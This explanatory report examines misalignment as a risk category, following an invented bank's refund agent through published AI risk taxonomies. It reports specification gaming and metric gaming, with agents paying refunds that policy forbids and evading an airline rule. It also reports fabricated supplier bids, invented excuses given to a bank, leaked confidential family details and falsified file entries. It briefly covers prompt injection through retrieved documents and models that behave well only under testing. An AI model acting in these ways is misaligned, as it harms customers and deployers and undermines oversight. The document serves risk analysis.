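# Misalignment as a category in AI risk management

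## What misalignment risk is, and the ideas needed to manage it

Misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that is inconsistent with the system's intended objective. That objective is what the organisation wants the system to achieve, including the limits on how it may do so. Misalignment risk is the possibility of harm from such behaviour, judged by its likelihood and consequences. The term "misalignment" comes from research on the safety of advanced AI, where writers often use it more narrowly and do not all agree on its meaning. The broader definition given here also covers ordinary events, such as a shop's chatbot offering a discount that the owner never approved.

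The broad sense is close to Carter Musheno's in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. He calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. His examples range from a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic to a model that lies to serve some further goal. He adds that no study has shown that a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable now in use) has lasting hostile aims. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause, and put misalignment beside misuse, where a person sets out to do harm, and systemic risk, which grows out of AI's place in the wider economy and society. On their account, misalignment arises despite good human intentions and requires neither an attack on the system nor a malfunction.

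Ordinary organisations have reason to care about misalignment because they now deploy AI agents, systems that plan and take actions through tools such as a booking or payment system. Chatbots that only produce text had already cost companies money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had made up. An agent can also act on its mistake without an employee stepping in. Delta's assistant mostly answered questions at first, but it can now cancel trips. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reports that in August 2026 a passenger complained that the assistant had cancelled her flight home after telling her that the flight remained booked. This is one customer's account, and the cause is unconfirmed. PYMNTS also reports that FINRA, which oversees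 American brokers, has warned firms about agents that act beyond the scope their users intended.

### A bank's refund agent

The example from here on is an invented bank, and all its figures are illustrative. The bank has bought access to a developer's language model and connected it to customer records and the payment system. The resulting agent's job is to settle fee disputes under the bank's refund policy. Each month it handles 100,000 customer sessions and grants 20,000 refunds averaging £60, for a total of £1.2 million.

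But the bank judges the agent by the share of disputes it closes without staff. Customers who are refused a refund often ask to speak to a person, which counts against the agent, while those who get one rarely do. Some time after launch, the agent begins to grant refunds that the policy forbids, such as a second goodwill refund to a customer who is allowed only one a year. The share of disputes closed without staff goes up, and the agent appears to be improving on the monthly dashboard.

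### The risk manager's vocabulary

*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and breaks it into causes, events and consequences. A cause is something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other causes. An event is an occurrence, a change of circumstances, or something expected that does not happen. A consequence is the outcome of the event for the organisation's objectives. For the refund agent, the causes include the measure the bank uses to judge it and its freedom to pay without a second check. The event is a payment that the policy forbids. The consequences include the lost money, unequal treatment of customers with the same claim, and perhaps trouble with the bank's auditors.

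The guidance warns against two common mistakes in stating a risk. The first is to write down a consequence, such as "financial loss from AI", which gives a symptom without a cause. The second is to restate an objective in the negative. This mistake is easy to make when managing misalignment, because the category is itself defined that way, as a system not doing what the organisation wanted. An entry that reads "the agent may be misaligned" therefore gives nobody anything to test or fix. A better entry is "the agent may grant refunds that the policy forbids, because the bank rewards it for closing disputes without staff", which names a behaviour that someone can look for and a cause that someone can remove.

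A control is anything that maintains or changes a risk. Controls can prevent an event, direct behaviour, detect what has gone wrong or correct it. At the bank, a payment system that rejects a second goodwill refund would be a preventive control, and a clear written instruction would be a directive one. A weekly review of sampled refunds would be detective, and a procedure for fixing wrong payments would be corrective. Controls can also create new risks. A block that is too strict would stop the agent from paying customers who are owed money.

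Inherent risk is the level of risk before controls, and residual risk is the level that remains after them. For the refund agent, the inherent level assumes that the agent can pay any sum to anyone based on the conversation alone. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) point out that most organisations have already taken at least small steps against a risk by the time they assess it. They therefore prefer the term current risk, meaning the level with existing measures in place. A bank that enters its current level in the column for inherent risk will underestimate the effect of its controls, or count it twice. The organisation then compares the residual risk with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. NIST's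 *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework for AI risk that the institute is now revising, notes that residual risk falls directly on end users and other people whom the system affects.

A risk taxonomy and a risk register hold this information. The taxonomy is a classified list of risks that helps an organisation identify and compare them, and the register is the organisation's record of the risks it has found. Quinn and colleagues' template for the register gives each risk a description, a category, estimates of likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, a chosen response with its cost, an owner and a status. The category comes from the taxonomy, and misalignment is hard to place in just one. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* lists thirteen example categories in an annex and does not present the list as complete. The refund agent could go under technology (a system that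 does not deliver the expected service), operations (an ineffective internal process that results in error) or finance. If three departments each choose a different category, the bank will record three small risks separately and will not see their common cause.

### How a system comes to depart from its objective

Misalignment can enter at any of several steps between what the bank wants and what its agent does. The developer trained the model using its own measures, long before the bank was involved. The bank's managers then turn their aim into a target and some written instructions. The finished system is used with customers whom neither party foresaw, and parts of it change while it runs.

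The simplest case of misalignment involves a badly chosen proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the intended objective, and it does damage when it leaves out something the organisation cares about. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told several models to run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and make more money than the others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds along the way. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test includes customers who demand refunds, but its single headline score is the money balance at the end of the year. That score doesn't distinguish profit made by good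 service from profit made by keeping money that belongs to customers.

A proxy in a manager's report affects a system only if it also influences how the system is trained or set up. The bank's staff might write the target into the agent's instructions, or train the model further on conversations that closed without staff involvement. They might also try several wordings of the instructions and keep the one with the best closure rate, without planning to build the target into the agent. This last route is easy to overlook because nobody tells the agent to close disputes by any means.

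Specification gaming means satisfying a stated measure or instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. Anthropic describes a case in the system card, or published test record, for its model Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulation, the model played an airline's service agent under a policy that prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and it was expected to refuse such requests. Instead it found two ways around the policy. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, which it reasoned was not a "modification". The other was to move the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then change the flight. The model's written reasoning referred to the passengers' distress, and Anthropic attributed the behaviour to empathy. The behaviour disappeared when the testers rewrote the policy to state that it was meant to prevent every way of making a change.

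This case counts as gaming because the definition depends on the objective the airline intended, and a rule against changes achieves little if two permitted steps add up to a change. It is still fair to ask whether the policy was at fault rather than the model, since a customer might thank a human agent who found the same route, and a manager might not object. The case also shows how gaming differs from a bad proxy, although the two often occur together. A bad proxy is a fault in what people asked for, so it belongs among the causes of a risk, while gaming is something the system does and belongs among the events.

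Training can also leave a model with a goal that fails to carry over to new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose that human raters reward answers that seem helpful. As long as the model can answer the questions correctly, seeming helpful and being right earn the same reward, so no one can tell from the results which of the two it has learned. If a customer then asks something the model can't answer, a model that has learned to seem helpful still answers fluently and misleads the customer. CSIS attributes the habit of answering confidently without knowledge to rewards of this kind. A case from April 2025 may be an example. The support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription was limited to a single device, and the company had to explain that it had no such policy, according to PYMNTS. But a simple gap in the bot's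 information would look the same from outside, and telling the two apart takes tests under varied conditions.

Sometimes the instructions conflict. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, asked six assistants to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline. The simulated passenger told them to try everything and said that she would do nothing herself, but her bank would not proceed until she had verified her identity. An assistant could not satisfy both, and the honest course was to report that the task had stalled. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead invented reasons for her absence, telling the bank first that she was overseas and later that she had poor phone reception, according to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*. Vals AI ran each model only once, in one scenario, so the test shows that such behaviour can occur but is weak evidence of how often it does.

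Finally, a system that behaved well at launch may stop doing so because something in it has changed. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths upgraded its shopping assistant, Olive, using Google's Gemini platform. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that customers then shared screenshots of the assistant rambling about its "mother", and that later checks found it giving unclear or wrong answers on basic prices. The timing suggests that the upgrade was the cause but doesn't prove it. A change of data can have the same effect without a new model. If the bank revises its refund policy and the agent keeps consulting last year's document, the agent will depart from the objective because the objective has changed.

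The refund agent's forbidden payments could have had any of these causes, and the bank cannot tell which from the payments alone. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better target will not help much if the developer replaced the underlying model in the week before the payments began.

### Whose objective

The primer's phrase "developers or users" leaves out, or at least blurs, the deployer, which has the most at stake in the bank's case. The developer trains the underlying model and intends it to be helpful, honest and safe across many uses. The deployer, here the bank, uses the model for a particular purpose. The user, here the customer, makes a particular request. NIST observes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that deployers may not recognise risks in their own use that differ from those the developer considered.

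Sometimes one organisation fills two of these roles. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used its own model to run a small shop in its San Francisco office and instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products. Most deployers are in a weaker position because they did not train the model. They rely on written instructions and the limits they build around it.

A system can serve one party and fail another. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes an unverified Reddit post in which the owner of a small British business said a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order worth more than £8,000. If the story is true, the user got what he asked for at the deployer's expense, though hard bargaining like this is also close to misuse. In the vending simulation, the agent carried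 out its operator's instruction to the simulated customers' detriment. An assistant can also act against a user's interests while carrying out that user's request. In the train-ticket experiment, the assistant Fable 5.1 took details of the passenger's sick mother from a confidential email and passed them to five organisations, which TechRadar lists as the train operator, the ticket seller, the bank and two ombudsmen. The passenger had asked for everything possible, but it is hard to believe that she meant this.

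In practice, a deployer such as a bank can judge a system's alignment against the objective it intended for the system, provided that objective includes the limits set by law and fair dealing. Without those limits, a system that faithfully carried out an unfair policy would count as aligned. Grey and Segerie use a broader definition, in which a misaligned system pursues outcomes that conflict with human values. This would cover the system with the unfair policy, but it gives a bank much less to measure against.

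The refund agent has failed by the bank's standard, but few people have a reason to report it. The customer is happy to have an extra £60. The developer, if it saw the conversation, would see a polite model resolving a complaint. The bank will find the fault only when someone compares the payments with the policy.

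## How published risk taxonomies define misalignment

A bank that wants to classify its refund agent's forbidden payments will usually start from a published risk taxonomy. These taxonomies differ on what behaviour must be inconsistent with to count as misalignment, whether the system must know that it is deviating, and whether misalignment is a cause, an event or a harm. The refund agent is an obvious case of misalignment under some definitions and does not qualify under others.

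### Two versions of one entry for finance

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, publishes a catalogue of the risks that generative AI poses to financial firms and measures against them. Entry 14 deals with misalignment, and its scope has changed a great deal. An early, undated version, *Inadequate system alignment*, covers any behaviour that does not fit the intended goal, whether that goal is the aim of a whole project or a requirement for a single query. One example is a system meant to maximise profit that suggests exploiting regulatory loopholes. Another is a system that selects job candidates who perform well but is unfairly biased against part of the population. An aligned system can also become misaligned because its outputs vary, a new version of the model replaces the old one, or the information it draws on changes.

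The refund agent fits this entry easily, but so does almost anything else that can go wrong with an AI system. FINOS counts the profit-seeking system as misaligned because of its effect on other people, even though it did what the company asked if the company asked only for profit. The example makes sense only if the goal includes legal and ethical limits, which the entry doesn't state. FINOS also warns that a company that automates a process completely may end up with nobody who knows anything about the task or answers for it. That could happen even if the system worked exactly as intended.

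The current entry is much more specific. Version 3 of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), dated 26 October 2026, lists it as RI-14, "Inadequate System Alignment", and ties it to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the language model with the user's question. Misalignment occurs when the model's answer seems coherent and relevant but diverges from the business purpose, regulatory requirements or the institution's policies. This wording predates version 3, as it also appears in an earlier copy, FINOS's *Inadequate System Alignment*.

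RI-14 lists six patterns:

- **Retrieval-response disconnect.** The answer contradicts or misreads the retrieved documents, for example by leaving out a regulatory exception to the rules on who can get a loan.
- **Context window limitations.** Caveats drop out because the documents are longer than the text the model can take in at once.
- **Domain knowledge gaps.** The documents do not fully answer the question, and the model fills the gap with plausible but incorrect information from its training.
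- **Scope boundary violations.** A system licensed to give general account information offers investment advice.
- **Prompt injection via retrieved content.** Text in the document store manipulates the model's answer and can make it ignore its safety guidelines.
- **Tone and compliance mismatches.** The answer is too casual or too certain for a formal financial communication.

Knowledge gaps overlap with another entry in the same catalogue, RI-04, on hallucination, which means confident but false or invented output. FINOS describes the same mechanism there, explaining that a RAG system's answer mixes facts from its prompt with information the model retained from training, and that no reliable method restricts the answer to the facts in the prompt. One RI-04 example is a compliance chatbot that wrongly says a type of transaction is exempt from anti-money-laundering reports and cites a clause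 that does not exist. If it did so because the right document was missing, the case also belongs under RI-14.

Prompt injection overlaps with security risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue of AI risks, which lists prompt injection as an attack that someone carries out for their own benefit. Suppose a customer of the bank uploads a letter containing a hidden instruction to approve the refund, and the agent obeys. The payment departs from the bank's objective, but the bank has been attacked, and it needs to control what enters the document store and find out who sent the letter. Misalignment, as defined earlier, concerns a system that is not under attack. RI-14 includes both kinds of case, because its injection pattern covers malicious content as well as content that is merely badly formatted.

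Misalignment also covers failures that a check for false statements would not find, such as scope violations and mismatches of tone. The account-information system's investment advice would be misaligned even if a licensed adviser agreed with every word, because the system had no authority to give it.

The newer entry, RI-14, fits the refund agent less well than the old one did. It concerns what a system tells people, and the agent's messages may be accurate and polite while its payments break the policy. The nearest pattern is the scope violation, since the agent exceeded its authority, but FINOS describes that pattern in terms of advice and recommendations. The entry's account of how alignment drifts over time applies better. It includes changes to the documents, updates to the model and users finding new ways to interact with the system. At the bank, for example, customers might learn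 that asking for a human tends to produce a refund.

### What the behaviour must be inconsistent with

IBM's atlas uses a wider standard than RI-14. Bagehorn and colleagues intend it as a shared vocabulary that companies can use to decide which risks apply to a planned use. In March 2025, the atlas sorted risks into four categories by origin, such as the model's input or output, and then by dimensions such as fairness. IBM has since added entries for agents, two of which are in a dimension called value alignment.

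IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, last updated on 27 May 2025, covers actions by agents that are not aligned with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines and policies. The forbidden payments count because they violate the bank's refund policy. IBM lists several ways misaligned actions can occur. An agent may apply a learned goal to a new situation where it does not fit, choose tools or resources in a biased way, use deception to reach its goal, or compromise its values to work with another agent. People may also use the agent beyond its intended purpose. This last case is a decision by the deployer or the user, and the remedy is to restrict who can use the agent and for what, regardless of the agent's own tendencies.

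The other entry, IBM's *Over- or under-reliance on AI agents risk for AI*, concerns how far users trust an agent. They may accept behaviour that is probably undesirable, or refuse to trust the agent when they should. An agent that follows the refund policy perfectly could still cause this problem if customers did not believe its answers. A bank that counted everything in IBM's value alignment category as misalignment would therefore be counting its customers' attitudes as well as its agent's conduct.

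The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other taxonomies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that the repository's fourth version contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. The repository sorts them into seven domains, and misalignment falls under subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That heading suggests a narrow category, since few people would say a refund agent with a badly chosen target has goals of its own.

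Some of what MIT files there is broader. PromptRiskDB's *Technical vulnerabilities (The risk of misalignment)*, a copy of one record from subdomain 7.1, defines alignment as whether a model operates in accordance with its designers' goals. A misaligned model may pursue objectives other than the intended ones. An agent that pursues closed cases instead of correct refunds meets this definition. One record out of more than 1,700 proves little about the subdomain, but the mismatch is to be expected given how MIT built the repository. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, it keeps the vocabulary of its sources instead of converting them to a single one. The repository is useful for looking up how others have described a risk, but its headings are an unreliable guide to what a bank should count.

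The MIT record also measures behaviour against the designers' goals and, like the CSIS primer, leaves out the deployer's. FINOS and IBM avoid this problem by referring to business purpose and policies, which the deployer sets.

### Whether the system must know

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on the safety of advanced AI divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. According to *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the report, misalignment means that the AI system "takes actions that it knows the developer didn't intend". The broader taxonomies don't require this knowledge. Elsewhere the summary defines misalignment a little more narrowly, as harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, since an unintended action may do no harm. One example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to its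 overseers' scrutiny.

The taxonomy distinguishes misalignment from three other areas of risk. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

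DeepMind separates misalignment from mistakes because it groups risks by the measures that work against them. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, verification and redundancy, can greatly reduce mistakes because the system isn't working against the tests. The report's summary describes a misaligned AI, by contrast, as an adversary. A system that can predict what its overseers want to see may behave that way during a test and differently afterwards. The report therefore proposes two lines of defence. The first applies to the model and consists of robust training and amplified oversight (oversight that uses AI to help people judge a system's work). The second applies to the surrounding system and consists of monitoring and access control, which should limit the damage even if the model is misaligned.

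The payments alone don't show whether the refund agent is misaligned in this sense. If the agent consulted last year's policy and believed that a second goodwill refund was allowed, it made a mistake. If it had the current policy, noted that the customer had already received a refund, and paid anyway, the case for misalignment is much stronger. Even then, the definition refers to the developer's intent, and the agent broke the bank's rule. To apply the definition, the bank would have to argue that the developer wanted its model to follow a deployer's lawful instructions.

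Evidence is the harder problem, because a deployer cannot observe what a model knows. The deployer can read the agent's written reasoning, if the developer makes it available, and check which documents the agent retrieved, but these may not settle the question. In the airline simulation described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning is consistent both with knowingly evading the rule against changes and with misreading a badly written rule.

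The MIT repository, by contrast, records who caused each risk (a person or an AI), whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. These labels are separate from the seven domains, so a risk can be in the misalignment subdomain whatever its intent label. IBM's entry does not require knowledge either, although deception is one of its examples.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a distinction that is easier to apply, between a model that succeeds at something people do not want and one that fails at something they do want. An agent that gets better at closing disputes by paying out is an example of the first, and an agent that misreads dates and grants refunds after the deadline is an example of the second. The distinction doesn't settle what the agent knew, but it is useful to the bank because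 a more capable model would probably fix the misread dates and could make the needless payouts worse.

### MIRI's proposal and NIST's profile

In April 2024 NIST published a draft profile for generative AI for comment, as a companion to its general framework for AI risk. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), listed twelve risks. It mentioned misalignment under the sixth, "Human-AI Configuration", rather than listing it separately. This risk covered arrangements of people and AI systems that can result in over-reliance, emotional entanglement, "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes", and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

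The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the transition to AI smarter than humans, objected to this placement. In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF*, submitted on 1 June 2024, MIRI asked NIST to add misalignment as a separate category, defined as risks that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviours do not align with human values, intentions or expectations. MIRI argued that misalignment needs different measurements, precautions and mitigations from other problems between people and AI, and that it can arise without any human interaction with the system.

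MIRI also proposed that Human-AI Configuration keep algorithmic aversion (unwarranted distrust of a system's output), automation bias or over-reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. The new category would cover unwanted goal-directed behaviour, mis-specified goals, deception, manipulation, power-seeking, long-term planning and the deployment of agents without suitable safeguards. MIRI added that these risks come from people's inability to steer AI systems precisely, not from a lack of capability in the systems. This explanation makes the category narrower than its definition. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong fails to meet human expectations, so it fits the definition, but the explanation excludes it because the error comes from a lack of capability.

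NIST approved the final profile on 25 July. The final *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) still has twelve risks, and misalignment is not one of them. The definition of Human-AI Configuration no longer mentions misalignment. It now covers anthropomorphism, algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement, which is almost exactly the list that MIRI had proposed to leave under that heading. The final version matches half of MIRI's proposal, because NIST removed the misalignment material from Human-AI Configuration but did not create a new category for it. Whether MIRI's letter influenced the change is unknown, since NIST received many comments and the match could be a coincidence.

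The profile's stated scope suggests one reason for the omission, but that reason applies to only part of the category. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems. MIRI had conceded that the AI systems of the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. But it also pointed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what it expects they want to hear, which researchers had already documented in leading models. Badly specified goals were no more speculative. NIST could have limited the category to misalignment already seen in use and stayed within its stated scope.

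NIST left room to add risks in future updates, but its online record of the profile, last changed on 8 April 2026, still cites the 2024 edition, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). A bank that builds its register from the twelve risks will therefore find no obvious place for the refund agent. Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, covers false statements, and "Value Chain and Component Integration" covers faults that enter through suppliers. An accurate message announcing a forbidden payment is not confabulation, and the payment falls under the supplier category only if the bank can trace it to the developer's model.

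### How well the taxonomies cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, compared the company's taxonomy with 18 other frameworks. For each of the taxonomy's eight published categories, they marked whether a framework contained a close or exact match, only a weaker match, or nothing. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more frameworks, while agentic AI had close matches in five. The EU AI Act and NIST's general framework had only weaker matches for agentic AI, and the remaining eleven had none. Those eleven include NIST's generative AI profile and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

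The article's text lists fewer direct matches than its table. It names IBM's atlas and three frameworks written with agents in mind: AIUC-1, a standard that auditors can assess systems against; the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile; and a top-ten list from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. The table also gives a close match to AIR 2024, a taxonomy compiled from government regulations and company policies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly, because laws and standards take years to negotiate and agents came into use within about eighteen months. The close match to AIR 2024 is an exception, though it does not affect their argument about binding law.

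These matches are a company's judgements about its own categories. Its auditors made them by hand and call them tentative. More than half of the taxonomy's 70 subcategories are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check every match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do cite a separate analysis by Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), who found the EU AI Act "not ready for agents".

Covering agents is also different from covering misalignment. The MIT repository has a subdomain for AI that pursues the wrong goals, but is not marked as covering agentic AI. The Eticas category for agentic AI is about what agents do, including their use of tools, the unintended consequences of their actions and conflicting objectives among several agents. One of its examples is an agent with permission to delete files that interprets an instruction too broadly. Eticas has no separate category for misalignment and puts a system's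 agreement with expected behaviour under reliability, alongside accuracy and consistency. The refund agent would therefore fall under reliability, because it does not behave as expected, and also under agentic AI, because it moves money.

OWASP's 2026 list for agentic applications has close matches in only two of the eight Eticas categories, agentic AI and security. Galdon Clavell and colleagues place entries such as tool misuse, memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent stores for later) and unsafe code execution under security. They treat these as ways agents give attackers more targets. The list has no match under reliability. A security team can use it to protect the refund agent from outsiders, but the bank should not expect it to cover an agent that departs from the policy when nobody is attacking it.

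### Cause, event or harm

The UK government's guidance on risk, described earlier, separates causes, events and consequences. Most taxonomies of AI risk do not, and IBM's publications use misalignment in all three roles. *Misaligned actions* describes an event, since the agent does something. The atlas of March 2025 includes a training-data risk called improper data curation. Bagehorn and colleagues are concerned that it leads to a model that does not behave in accordance with the intended values, so misalignment is the consequence of badly prepared data. IBM's *What is AI alignment?*, an introduction for general readers, presents bias, reward hacking (specification gaming during training), misinformation and existential risk as risks of misalignment, which makes misalignment their cause.

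None of these uses is wrong, because each step in a chain is a consequence of the step before and a cause of the one after. But an organisation that copies entries from several taxonomies into one register could list "improper data curation", "misaligned actions" and "biased outcomes" as three risks when they are steps in the same chain. The register would then overstate the number of problems, and the three risk owners might each assume that another had dealt with the root cause.

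RI-14 has a milder form of the same mixture, because it lists impacts such as compliance violations and customer harm separately. Its six patterns still combine causes, such as a context window that is too small, with events, such as investment advice outside the system's authority. A tester can look for the advice directly, but can only infer that the context window is too small by changing the length of the documents and seeing how the answers change.

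Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider this the most important choice in the design of a taxonomy. They object to lists that mix dataset bias, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity in the development team, because an auditor has to measure the outcomes, look for the mechanism and recommend a change to the root cause. Their own entries name an abstract harm and then list the mechanisms through which it appears. For the refund agent, the harms would be money paid against policy and unequal treatment of customers, the mechanism would be repeated goodwill refunds, and the root cause would be the closure target.

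The table shows how each source answers the three questions. Where a definition does not mention knowledge, the answer is no.

| Source and entry | Version or date | Inconsistent with | Must the system know? | Cause, event or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS, early entry | Undated | The intended goal | No | Event |
| FINOS, RI-14 | Version 3, 26 October 2026 | Business purpose, regulation and the institution's policies | No | Event, with causes among the patterns |
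| IBM, misaligned actions | 27 May 2025 | Human values, ethics, guidelines and policies | No, though deception is included | Event |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, subdomain 7.1 | Version 4, 2026 | Human goals or values | No, intent has a separate label | Cause of malfunction and harm, in the record quoted above |
| Google DeepMind, as given in *Risk Areas* | 2025 | The developer's intent | Yes | Event, grouped by what drives it |
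| NIST, draft profile | April 2024 | Goals or desired outcomes | No | Consequence of how people and AI work together |
| MIRI, proposed category | 1 June 2024 | Human values, intentions or expectations | No | Cause |
| NIST, final profile | July 2024 | No such category | – | – |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues, under reliability | Version 3.0.0, July 2026 | Expected behaviour | No | Harm, with mechanisms listed separately |

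### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that it covers the problems deployers actually encounter. Air Canada's chatbot made up a fare policy, and Woolworths' assistant gave wrong answers about prices. Both companies had a problem to deal with, whether or not their systems had deviated knowingly. A deployer normally sees the behaviour first and learns the cause later, if at all. When the bank discovers the forbidden refunds, it can compare them with the policy and open an entry in the register that afternoon. If the category required knowing deviation, the bank could not classify the refunds until an investigation had finished, and the investigation might never reach an answer.

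The broad definition groups together problems that need different treatment. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the bank records 100 misaligned refunds in a quarter. In 97 of them, the agent relied on an outdated document. In the other three, it had the current policy, recognised that the refund was forbidden and entered a false reason in the customer's file. The bank replaces the document, and the next quarter's total is five. The dashboard shows a 95% improvement, but three of the five refunds again involved false entries, which would worry an auditor most. These continued because a better document doesn't make an agent more honest in its records.

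A narrow definition keeps attention on those three cases, which is the strongest part of both MIRI's argument and DeepMind's. If an agent may be misreporting what it does, the bank needs evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as the payment ledger, and limits that hold whatever the agent intends. These controls cost money and slow the work down, so it makes sense to identify the cases that need them rather than spend the same amount on every outdated document.

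A narrow definition excludes most of the problems a deployer meets, and the few cases that remain are hard to prove. The strictest version requires a system with lasting aims of its own, and the CSIS primer found no study that had shown hostile aims of this kind in a deployed frontier model. A risk register that used this definition would probably stay empty, and managers might take that as good news. DeepMind's definition is less strict because a single knowing act is enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have met it in the train-refund test, when it gave the passenger's bank two different invented reasons for her absence. It is hard to see how both could have been honest mistakes.

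The more a definition of misalignment depends on future capabilities or hidden intentions, the easier it is for a standards body to set the whole category aside as speculative. It can then drop ordinary cases too, as NIST did with the mention of mis-specified goals in its draft profile.

For a deployer, the broad definition is the better basis for the category, provided that the register has a separate field for knowledge. The MIT repository's separate label for intent is a model for this. The field needs three values because "unknown" will often be the accurate entry. The refund agent's entry would be "unknown" until somebody had compared its written reasoning with the version of the policy it retrieved. If the reasoning quoted the one-refund rule correctly and the agent still made the payment, the bank would have grounds to change the entry and stop relying on the agent's own notes.

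## Telling misalignment apart from data leakage, outages, vendor lock-in and other failures

The bank has to decide whether an event is misalignment before it can ask what its agent knew. The same agent and supplier also create other risks, and most of these already have an owner. The security team deals with leaks, the operations team with outages, and procurement with suppliers. An event that goes to the wrong team will probably get the wrong remedy.

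### What the organisation loses

Data leakage happens when information reaches someone who should not have it. Entry RI-02 in FINOS's catalogue covers leaks from vector stores. These databases hold documents as lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. People cannot read an embedding directly, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from it. An attacker can also check whether a particular fact is in the store. In FINOS's example, someone embeds the sentence "Company A to acquire Company B" and looks for a close match, which could reveal that staff are discussing a secret takeover. RI-02 also covers prompt logs and caches, while RI-01 covers data that escapes through a model hosted by an outside supplier. In all of these cases, the agent may have answered every customer correctly.

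Unavailability is a loss of service. RI-07 lists supplier outages, servers that run out of graphics memory, and "denial of wallet", where heavy use runs up costs or hits a usage limit until the service slows or stops. While the refund agent is down, it pays nobody, so the harm is that refunds are delayed.

Vendor lock-in means that a customer cannot change supplier at a reasonable cost. None of the 24 risk entries in version 3 of the catalogue has lock-in as its title. The nearest passage is in RI-07, where FINOS warns that a system tightly coupled to one proprietary supplier may be unable to switch to another during an outage. FINOS thus treats lock-in as something that makes outages worse. But a bank can also be locked in to a supplier whose service never fails, and it may notice only when the supplier raises the price or changes the model.

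GFMA's *Response to Consultation*, a reply by a trade association for financial firms to the international Financial Stability Board, explains why buying from two suppliers may not reduce vendor lock-in. Each large AI company has its own guardrails (software limits on what a model may say or do), audit logs and control interfaces. A bank with two suppliers has to build and monitor two sets of controls, neither of which works with the other's model, and GFMA thinks this can make lock-in worse. It adds that firms may be unable to substitute one AI system for another and may lack the bargaining power to demand better terms. GFMA has an interest in this conclusion, because it wants regulators to treat reliance on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system instead of leaving each firm to manage it. It also asks the Board to say whether "concentration risk" means dependence on one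 provider, one model or one infrastructure. The distinction matters because a bank that buys from two companies reselling the same model still depends on that one model.

Misalignment can harm an organisation without a data leak, an outage or vendor lock-in. When a bank's refund agent makes its first forbidden payment, customer data may be safe, the service may be running, and the bank may be free to leave its supplier. The loss comes from what the agent does, so monitoring designed for the other three risks would show nothing unusual.

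### Four questions to ask in order

The bank can classify most events with four questions:

1. Did the system act, or did it fail to run?
2. Was an outsider steering it?
3. Did people use it outside its purpose?
4. Did it lack the information or ability to do better?

The order starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather. Server logs usually show whether the system ran, while testing whether it could have done better may take days.

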